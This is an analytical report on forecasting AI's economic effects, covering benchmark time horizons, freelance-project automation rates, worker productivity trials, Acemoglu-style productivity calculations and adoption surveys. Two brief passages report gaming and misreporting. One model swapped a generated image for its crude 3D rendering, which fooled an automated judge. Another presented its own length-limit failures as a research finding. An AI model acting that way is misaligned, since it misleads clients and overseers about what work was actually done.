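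On METR's logistic curve, with a typical slope of 0.86, the tasks an AI system completes 98 percent of the time are about 90 times shorter than those it completes half the time. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours would reach 98 percent reliability on tasks of about 26 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit its upper end separately. The METR author estimates that measuring the horizon at 99 percent would take about 300 very different tasks in each length bracket, almost none of them faulty. No test of that quality exists, so nobody knows how fast AI is improving at the level of reliability that unsupervised work often requires.

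The need for supervision also does not shrink as fast as the time horizon grows. If a system with twice the horizon needs a person's help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take longer to fix.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

GDPval measures whether an expert prefers the AI's product, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, together with the client's brief and input files. The 240 projects include product design, animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the freelancer's,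 and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of the index's 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Most were cheap, and Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts their combined value at $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total for all 240. Of the failed submissions in Scale AI's analysis, 45.6 percent were below professional quality, and 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders.

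Thirteen months later, the best rate was 41.3 percent. The later figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
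| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way at a rate near 20 percent, so the four systems between 15.8 and 21.3 percent are hard to rank. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is far too large to be chance, but not all of it came from better models. For the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each system a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The evaluators say this loop improved results. To measure how fast the models themselves improved, a forecaster would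 need to see the old models run in the new set-up.

Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the whole amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for the human version. The true cost was lower, because the evaluators set the limit so that few projects would reach it. But a client would also have had to find out which 38 of the 240 results were acceptable.

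Assessing how well AI systems do paid work is hard even for AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier systems, where it matched the human verdicts on average. On newer systems it was far too generous. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8 percent, while human evaluators gave them 6.25 and 8.33 percent, though it still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its actual 3D model, which was crude. A judge that can't use the 3D software won't detect the substitution. Extrapolations from automatically graded "real work" are likely to have the same bias, which grew here as the systems improved.

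The last jump in the table, from 17.9 to 41.3 percent, happened between two successive versions of one model. Scores for that pair rose much less on *Humanity's Last Exam* (65.6 to 74.2 percent) and on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work (61.5 to 66.1 percent). They rose sharply on reading charts (44.8 to 73.4 percent) and controlling simulated robots (27.6 to 64.9 percent). Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design. A plausible explanation is that poor perception had been holding AI back on many design projects at once, and that the new model removed much of that obstacle. If so, the jump is real progress on this kind of freelance work, but it would make little sense to expect gains to continue at the same rate.

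### The work of one research group

Epoch AI, which runs several of the benchmarks that forecasters extrapolate, has tested AI on its own staff's work, holding it to the same standard as the staff. In its *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging AI's attempts by hand and repeating the exercise as AI improves. The agents failed every task Ho gave them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

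In October 2026, Epoch ran the first larger round, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because the criteria it met may be the easy ones and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

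In a second round in November, none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index of general capability. This 17-point gap makes it harder to infer a model's usefulness from a capability index.

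A test like this can also make progress look slower than it is, because tasks that AI masters are removed while the hard ones stay. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. The test also covers only a few tasks of each kind, all from one small organisation whose staff study AI for a living, so the results are better evidence of how AI fails at open-ended work than of what share of the economy it could take over.

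### Timing people at work

Tests of finished products don't directly measure how much time a worker saves. METR tried to measure this with a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They did 246 real tasks on those projects, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

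The developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24 percent, and after the study they believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

The developers were a small group who knew their code unusually well, so the slow-down doesn't carry over to programmers in general. Their misjudgement matters more for forecasting. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are cheap and common, but these developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they had just finished.

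Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the original study) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect, but both exclude the 19 percent slow-down METR measured in the original trial.

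The larger problem was that the developers who valued AI most no longer wanted to take part. Some refused to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could no longer tell how long any single task had taken.

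Suppose, for illustration, that developers kept a fifth of their tasks out of the trial, and that AI would halve the time those tasks take but save only 6 percent on the rest. The trial would measure a saving of 6 percent when the true average is about 15. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines how much such selection could change the estimate. The overall speed-up in METR's data is about 6 percent, and it rises to about 20 percent when the analysis gives more weight to the tasks and developers with high gains. The analyst chose those weights to test the effect of selection and does not present 20 percent as a best guess.

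METR thinks its raw figures are probably a lower bound on the speed-up, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Its Progress Report goes a little further, saying the data suggest "material acceleration". The original write-up is the better guide to the size of the effect, because it describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

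*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), by the economist Ali Merali, systematically varied the quality of the AI, which neither trial above did. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks using one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of the gain to more computing power in training and 44 percent to better algorithms. He estimates that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The measured gains were clearly smaller on tasks where the model had to work with tools over several steps.

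Merali's result is the closest available estimate of how model progress translates into working time, and it shows time savings growing much more slowly than capability. On METR's older, slower trend, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, while the same year of progress cuts the time a task takes by 8 percent. Compounded over ten years, that would make people 2.3 times as fast at those tasks, which is not a small effect but is far below the growth in METR's time horizon. However, the experiment used a fixed set of tasks that were short enough for people to finish during a study. Such an experiment could not record the large amount of time saved if an AI system became able to do a week-long job.

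Experiments like these cover a handful of occupations. Wan and colleagues tried to cover all 1,016 in the US government's catalogue of jobs by simulating the workers. For each of the catalogue's 18,796 tasks, a language model plays a worker using a chatbot, lists the steps, and estimates how long each takes with and without help. By these estimates, workers in 47 percent of occupations could save substantial time on at least half their tasks. Apart from a chatbot's inherent limits, such as having no body, the main obstacles to saving more time were privacy rules and proprietary computer systems.

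This study simulated time savings and did not time any real workers. METR's developers misjudged the effect of AI on work they had done themselves, and a language model simulating the work has less information than they did. Wan and colleagues also found that people rarely use Claude for 79 percent of the tasks on which the simulation predicts large savings. They interpret this as use lagging behind potential, but the same pattern would appear if the simulation had overestimated the savings. However, the simulated workers had only a chatbot, and an agent that can operate their software might save them more time.

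### Whether the gap is only a delay

People who extrapolate capability have a good answer to much of this, which is that scores on realistic tests start lower but rise just as fast. On this view, AI will do in paid work some years from now what it can do on benchmarks today. If the delay is constant, forecasters can keep the same trend and move the predicted dates later. This can be tested by checking whether scores on realistic work follow the path that benchmark scores took earlier, with the same delay throughout.

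The Remote Labor Index has so far followed the same pattern as other hard benchmarks. Its best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 41.3 percent 13 months later. The best scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* and on FrontierMath's hardest tier also started in single digits and climbed steeply within two years. Anyone who took the 2.5 percent as proof that AI was far from doing commercial work was wrong within about a year. *Remote Labor Index* itself said in October 2025 that most such work "remains far beyond" AI's capabilities.

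The record covers only thirteen months, though, and includes a change of tools and one very large jump. The index's past growth rate also can't be used to predict its future growth. The automation rate doubled about every three months over that period, and continuing at that pace would put it above 100 percent in early 2027, which is impossible.

It is also unclear which benchmark the index is supposed to trail. METR's time horizon is the natural candidate, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success on the index does not fall as projects take humans longer. AI still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but it finished some that take people hours within minutes. On GDPval, by contrast, success did fall steadily with the length of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly level in head-to-head comparisons on AA-Briefcase, with Opus slightly ahead,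 but one completes twice as many freelance projects as the other. Success at real work therefore probably lags capability by different amounts for different kinds of work, and a forecaster would need to know how much of the economy each kind makes up.

Time saved fits the idea of a delay much less well. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share of GDPval results that were good enough tripled. The time per task fell only 22 percent, from 464 minutes to 360, assuming workers try the AI once and do the task by hand if the result falls short. Merali's 8 percent a year is slower still. Savings that grow this slowly have a different slope from the benchmark curve, so moving that curve a few years to the right would not reproduce them. The slope differs because the formula for *T* includes 109 minutes of review however good the AI becomes.

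The same formula shows why the slow slope can't be extrapolated with much confidence. Once an AI system is reliable enough for people to stop checking its work, the time for an average GDPval task drops from 114 minutes to about five. Hong and colleagues expect automation to proceed in such steps, with people handing over each task when AI reaches the standard for it, as happened with Epoch's charts. If so, measured savings would stay modest for years as scores climb, and the savings would then grow quickly, at different times for different tasks. Current evidence can't distinguish this from a future in which the last few percentage points of reliability prove very hard to gain. If the horizon at 98 percent success grows as fast as the horizon at 50 percent, it runs about two years behind at the recent pace and nearly four at the older one, but METR has too few tasks to establish whether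 it does grow that fast.

Researchers would get better data by running one set of realistic tasks for several years with the same tools, budgets and human judges, and by repeating trials with workers. METR's experience suggests that these trials will get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

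All of this evidence comes from work that someone could hand over as a file. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, projects that require talking with the client, and projects whose success takes time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that AI is now almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, but adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. The remaining tasks have no series of scores to compare with the benchmarks, so a forecaster who assumes that AI will master them after a delay has to choose the length of that delay without data.

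## Turning task performance into a productivity estimate

After estimating how much AI saves on the tasks it can do, a forecaster adds up those savings across the economy. The best-known estimates use the same rule for this but differ by a factor of ten because economists put different numbers into it.

### Hulten's theorem

The rule comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for a share *s* of all costs in the economy and becomes cheaper by a proportion *c*, TFP rises by about *s* × *c*. For example, if a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources, or use the savings to produce about 0.5 percent more. With several tasks, the forecaster adds up the values of *s* × *c* for all of them.

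The theorem requires very little information. A forecaster doesn't have to trace how cheaper bookkeeping lowers the price of steel and then of cars, because bookkeeping's share of costs already reflects how much the economy depends on it. But the forecaster must assume that markets work reasonably well and that the change is small.

The second assumption matters more for AI than for most technologies. If the cost of a task falls by 10 percent, the same money buys 11 percent more of it, so it hardly matters whether 10 or 11 percent goes into the formula. If the cost falls by 90 percent, the same money buys 900 percent more, and the choice between 90 and 900 percent matters a great deal. The right figure depends on how much more of the task firms want once it costs less.

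### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu's 2024 calculation splits the theorem's two terms into four:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those that are profitable to automate × labour saving on each × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

Multiplying the exposed share by the profitable share gives 4.6 percent of tasks. Costs on those tasks fall by about 15 percent, so TFP rises by about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. MIT Stone Center's comparison of such forecasts, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (updated November 2026), lists Acemoglu's labour share as 53.5 percent and his total as 0.66 percent. Both totals are cited, and the labour share alone can explain the difference.

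The exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and GPT-4 went through the US government's catalogue of job tasks and marked a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They rated about 15 percent of tasks as exposed for a model used by itself, and between 47 and 56 percent for a model with extra software built around it, which the raters mostly had to imagine. Anyone who expects companies to build that software could therefore use the same study to support a figure more than twice Acemoglu's 20 percent. All these figures are based on judgements about what AI could do, without testing it on the tasks.

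The 23 percent comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, not language models. They compared the cost of building and running a vision system with the wages it would save. In one example, a small bakery's five bakers spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Measured by wages, automation paid for itself on only 23 percent of the exposed work. In the remaining cases, the costs of implementation may exceed the benefits, according to MIT Sloan's account of Acemoglu's paper.

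This is probably the weakest of the four inputs. The bakery would have to pay for a vision system that recognises its own ingredients, but it can rent a language model for a few dollars a month, so the fixed cost that rules out most vision projects is much smaller. Firms that use language models have other costs, such as connecting the model to their records and checking its work. These might keep the profitable share near 23 percent, but Svanberg and colleagues did not measure them.

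Acemoglu estimated the labour saving by averaging the results of two early experiments. In one, professionals did short writing tasks in 40 percent less time with ChatGPT, and in the other, customer-support staff with an AI assistant solved 14 percent more problems an hour. Both used models from 2023 or earlier. Later trials do not clearly show larger savings. METR's repeat trial with developers found savings of 18 percent for one group and 4 percent for the other, although selection effects probably lowered both figures.

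Acemoglu suspects that even 0.7 percent is too high. The experiments covered work that is easy to learn and has a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on work that depends on context. Allowing for that lowers his estimate to about half a percent. He described the main result as a "nontrivial, but modest effect".

### The same formula with larger inputs

In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel applied the same formula in *AI and Growth*, using their own reading of the evidence. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about as much as Acemoglu expects in ten years. The table, which uses the Stone Center's list of inputs, starts from Acemoglu's estimate and replaces his numbers with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time.

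| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Labour saving on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is extreme. Their exposure figure is a little above the top of Eloundou's range for models with extra software, and their saving per task matches the result of the writing experiment. In proportional terms, exposure accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap and the profitable share for another third. The saving per task, the only input that experiments with workers can measure, accounts for about a sixth. More trials like METR's would therefore do little to settle this disagreement.

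Aghion and Bunel also used history to estimate that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it has the same effect as earlier technological revolutions. Their task-based median is just below that range. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, but the historical estimate assumes that AI is comparable to those revolutions, which is part of what the forecast is meant to establish.

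Someone with no strong views about AI might choose round numbers that give an estimate well above Acemoglu's. Suppose that AI can help with half of all tasks, that firms use it for half of those within ten years, and that it saves 40 percent of the labour on each. With a labour share of 57 percent, TFP rises by 5.7 percent over the decade, eight times Acemoglu's result. However, this calculation uses the share of tasks that firms actually automate instead of the share that would be profitable to automate, and firms can take years to adopt profitable changes.

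The Stone Center also lists the inputs to the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks and firms use it in 20 percent of the instances of those tasks, which raises TFP by 0.7 percent over six years. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60 percent of instances, and the cost of each instance falls by 55 percent, which raises TFP by 13.4 percent over six years, or 2.1 points a year.

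This calculation cannot produce forecasts of 18 or 30 percent annual growth. If AI did every task in the economy and labour became free, costs would fall by 57 percent and the same resources would produce 2.3 times as much. Spread over a decade, that is about 9 percent growth a year, and the gain could happen only once. Anyone forecasting faster growth is relying on something outside the formula, such as AI workers that multiply as fast as factories can build chips, or AI research that speeds up invention. The formula also leaves out products that don't exist yet, because it only counts existing tasks becoming cheaper.

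### How large a saving to enter

Estimates of the saving per task can differ by much more than Acemoglu's 27 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 40 percent. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on the Anthropic Economic Index, a record of how people use Claude. Both estimates use the same theorem, and in both AI reaches 18 to 20 percent of wages. But Acemoglu's result is 0.06 percentage points a year and the other is 0.7 to 1.2, about 16 times as large. Adhikari attributes the gap to different figures for how much AI speeds up work. In laboratory experiments, people work 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times.

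How much that difference matters depends on whether the forecaster measures time saved or extra output per hour. Working 1.4 times as fast saves 29 percent of the time, and working ten times as fast saves 90 percent, about three times as much. The same two speeds raise output per hour by 40 and 900 percent, and the second gain is more than 20 times the first. Forecasters who accept the same evidence about speed will therefore find a much smaller gap if they use time saved than if they use extra output.

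The usage data also overstate how well Claude does on the typical task, because people bring it the work they expect it to do well. Nobody timed the same people doing the same work without it. In GDPval, GPT-5 was far faster than professionals, but the gain shrank to 12 percent once a professional had to check its output and redo the failures.

### The objection that AI will not stay as it is

Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, but its inputs describe AI at about the time it was measured. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this is the main reason the estimate is so low. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, repeats the calculation, gets 0.8 percent, and calls it a reasonable estimate for a technology one could describe as "LLMs [large language models], but better". He expects most of the economic gains from AI to come from tasks it cannot yet do at all,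 which a list of present abilities leaves out.

His best example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, showing what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025. Ng's rule of thumb in the same article was that AI could probably automate a mental task if a typical person can do it with less than a second of thought. Ng was describing the AI of 2016 and the near future, not forecasting ten years ahead. But an economist who had used the table to measure exposure would have missed nearly everything the 2023 exposure studies covered.

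Erdil's other examples are theories about what kind of thing AI is. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers would do well where a programmer can spell out the rules in advance, and deep learning soon made that requirement obsolete. A few years later, many economists came to see AI as a "prediction machine", after a book by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb which argued that AI would make prediction cheap. The description fit the systems of the time, which learned from labelled examples to classify pictures or flag fraud. Language models also learn by predicting, one piece of text at a time, but in 2018 one could not have inferred from the label that such a machine would write software.

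These cases show that lists of abilities go out of date. But they were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often a forecaster would be wrong to assume that new abilities will keep arriving.

The formula can show how much Erdil's objection changes the estimate. If he is completely right about exposure and AI can do every task in the economy by 2034, TFP would rise by 3.3 percent over the decade with Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, or about a third of a percentage point a year. That is five times Acemoglu's estimate but less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. For the gain to be large, better AI also has to be profitable on more tasks and save more on each.

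Some evidence suggests that AI will save more, since Merali found that each year of model progress cuts the time per task by about 8 percent. Ten years at that pace would turn a 27 percent saving into 68 percent. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's total only to 1.7 percent. If AI could do every task, half of them were profitable to automate, and those took 68 percent less labour, the total would be 18 percent, or 1.7 points a year. The objection is therefore strong if all the inputs rise together, but fairly weak if firms remain the obstacle.

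### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

Erdil does not want economists to switch to extending a benchmark trend, either. He concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do, there is no trend to extend, and he proposes to ask how hard the task is in principle. The human brain shows that certain resources are enough for any cognitive task that people can do, and Erdil lists four:

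- computing power of about 10^15 operations a second while working, which is roughly what the brain is thought to use;
- about 10^24 operations for learning, since a person lives for a billion seconds or so by the age of 30;
- as much training data as a person takes in over that time;
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a bound that Erdil bases on the size of the genome, which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10^45 operations.

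In March 2025, Erdil judged that AI companies already had the computing power for human-level AI and, for most tasks, the data, but still lacked the algorithm. He assumed that finding it could take anywhere from the computing power people had used so far, probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations in total, to an upper limit of 10^45 based on evolution, with every tenfold step equally likely. He expected the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps and implies a 16 to 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, arriving at a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He added that the true figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

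The calculation is much less reliable than its physical constants suggest. The limit of 10^45 comes from thermodynamics and provides almost no evidence of how much searching evolution did. If the limit were 10^35, the same method would give 33 to 60 percent before the halving. Treating every tenfold step as equally likely reflects ignorance, and it ignores that researchers don't search for algorithms blindly as evolution did.

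Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary enormously. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, gave 10^13 to 10^17 as a plausible range, and did not rule out more than 10^21. Thirty years of learning takes 10^26 operations at 10^17 a second, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025, but 10^30 at 10^21 a second, which is far more than any company has used. People have used this method to predict specific dates since at least 1999, when Ray Kurzweil started from 10^16 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

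The method has done better at predicting which abilities come first. It builds on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that seeing and moving, which people do without effort, are hard for machines, while some things people find hard are comparatively easy for them. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, but hardly any to perfect scientific ability. Eloundou and colleagues had found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models, but Erdil argued that such tasks should be among the more exposed in the long run. Since he wrote, AI has nearly mastered FrontierMath's hardest tier, while METR found it far behind at making coffee in a real kitchen. An economist could use this ordering to decide which tasks to add to the exposed share next, without relying on the brain-based dates.

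Erdil's own economic forecasts are also less dramatic than his criticism of Acemoglu suggests. Seven weeks after that essay, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for US growth above 5 percent a year was between 2055 and 2060. Acemoglu's forecast ends in 2034, two decades earlier, so Erdil could be right about where AI is heading even if growth until then stays close to what the academic economists expect.

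### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's view has changed little after two years of rapid progress. He set out his current position in July 2026 in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. According to a Chinese translation on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to replace people completely in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. That is close to the 4.6 percent of tasks in his 2024 calculation, although "replace completely" is a stricter test than the earlier paper used.

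He accepts that AI has done remarkable things in programming and radiology, but says it did them in something like laboratory conditions, where the context is clear. He thinks AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate a whole job, and that organisations have to change a lot before they can use a new technology well. He gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing out of it for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor market targeting and compatibility problems.

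This is a good reply to anyone who infers economic gains directly from a capability trend, but a weaker one to Erdil, because it mostly supports the 23 percent figure and not the 20 percent one. Acemoglu's reasons for expecting firms to be slow to use what AI can do apply whether AI can do a fifth of all tasks or all of them. In the speech example, part of the delay may also have come from technology that wasn't good enough yet, since a program with 95 percent accuracy gets one word in twenty wrong. If so, better AI would shorten the delay.

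In October 2026, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans (2026) collected them with his own answers in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities" and that AI could be very important and transformative, but he questioned how companies produce those capabilities. He suspects that training systems to hit targets nobody can fully specify makes them brittle and more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. If he is right, test scores could keep rising while the share of work that firms can safely hand over to AI stays small.

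Gans, who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, answers that AI can be both distorted and superintelligent, and that people will learn to manage its distortions by using it, as they have learned to manage one another's. He objects to Acemoglu's remedy of keeping AI within safe domains because it would stop the experiments through which people find uses for the technology. The remedy would also limit the share of tasks that firms automate, making Acemoglu's forecast more likely to come true.

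Acemoglu also objects to the direction of AI development. He wants companies to build tools that make workers more capable, and has called the marketing of AI agents as replacements for people "just a losing proposition" (*MIT Technology Review*, quoted in MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*). He thinks AI designed to assist people would raise productivity more than AI designed to imitate them. On that view, his low forecast is partly a prediction that the industry will keep building AI that imitates people.

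National statistics are not yet enough to tell who is right. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Acemoglu would expect a small effect so far, but Aghion and Bunel's inputs would also produce one early in the decade if firms reach the 50 percent share only towards the end of it.

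## Estimating how fast businesses take AI up

A forecaster who has estimated how much AI saves per task must also estimate what share of the suitable work people will do with AI, and by when. Korinek and colleagues assume 20 to 60 percent by 2030, depending on the scenario. Surveys count the people or firms that use AI at all, not the share of suitable work done with it, and their 2026 rates range from 16 to 89 percent.

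### Which adoption rate to extend

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026, including people who never use AI for work. For US businesses, the main source is a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which plots the Census data, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

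Estimates of the share of workers who use AI depend on how often a person must use it to be counted as a user. In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. A year earlier, the shares were 45 and 10 percent, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). While 89 percent said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business, only 37 percent credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

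The table shows how fast each measure grew over about a year. OpenAI's starting figure comes from Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weekly users, worldwide | 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 20 months |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October 2026) | 21 months |
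| US employees using AI at least a few times a year | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) | 51 months |
| US employees using AI daily | 10% (August 2025) | 16% (August 2026) | 18 months |
| Organisations reporting any profit effect | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | no growth |

Extending the third row suggests that uptake is levelling off, while extending the fourth suggests that it is still climbing fast, even though both rows are based on answers from the same employees. The third row is nearly useless for a growth forecast because it counts a person who asks a chatbot one question a quarter the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. Daily use is a better measure, though it still doesn't show how much of the day people spend using AI.

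### Why surveys from the same month disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three US surveys from late 2025. The Census survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54 percent at firms that used language models.

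Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The Census rate weights all firms equally, regardless of size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms but employ only 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI most, and they make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

Firm size can't explain the whole gap, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's data by employment, and the rate rises from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78 percent. Allen suggests other reasons for the gap. The Census question may lead firms to report only substantial use, some respondents don't know what their colleagues do, and senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI. He treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI.

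Payment records do not depend on what people choose to report. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from Ramp, a corporate-card company, in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That is twice the Census rate, but the index covers only Ramp's customers. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and does not record how much businesses use the products they pay for.

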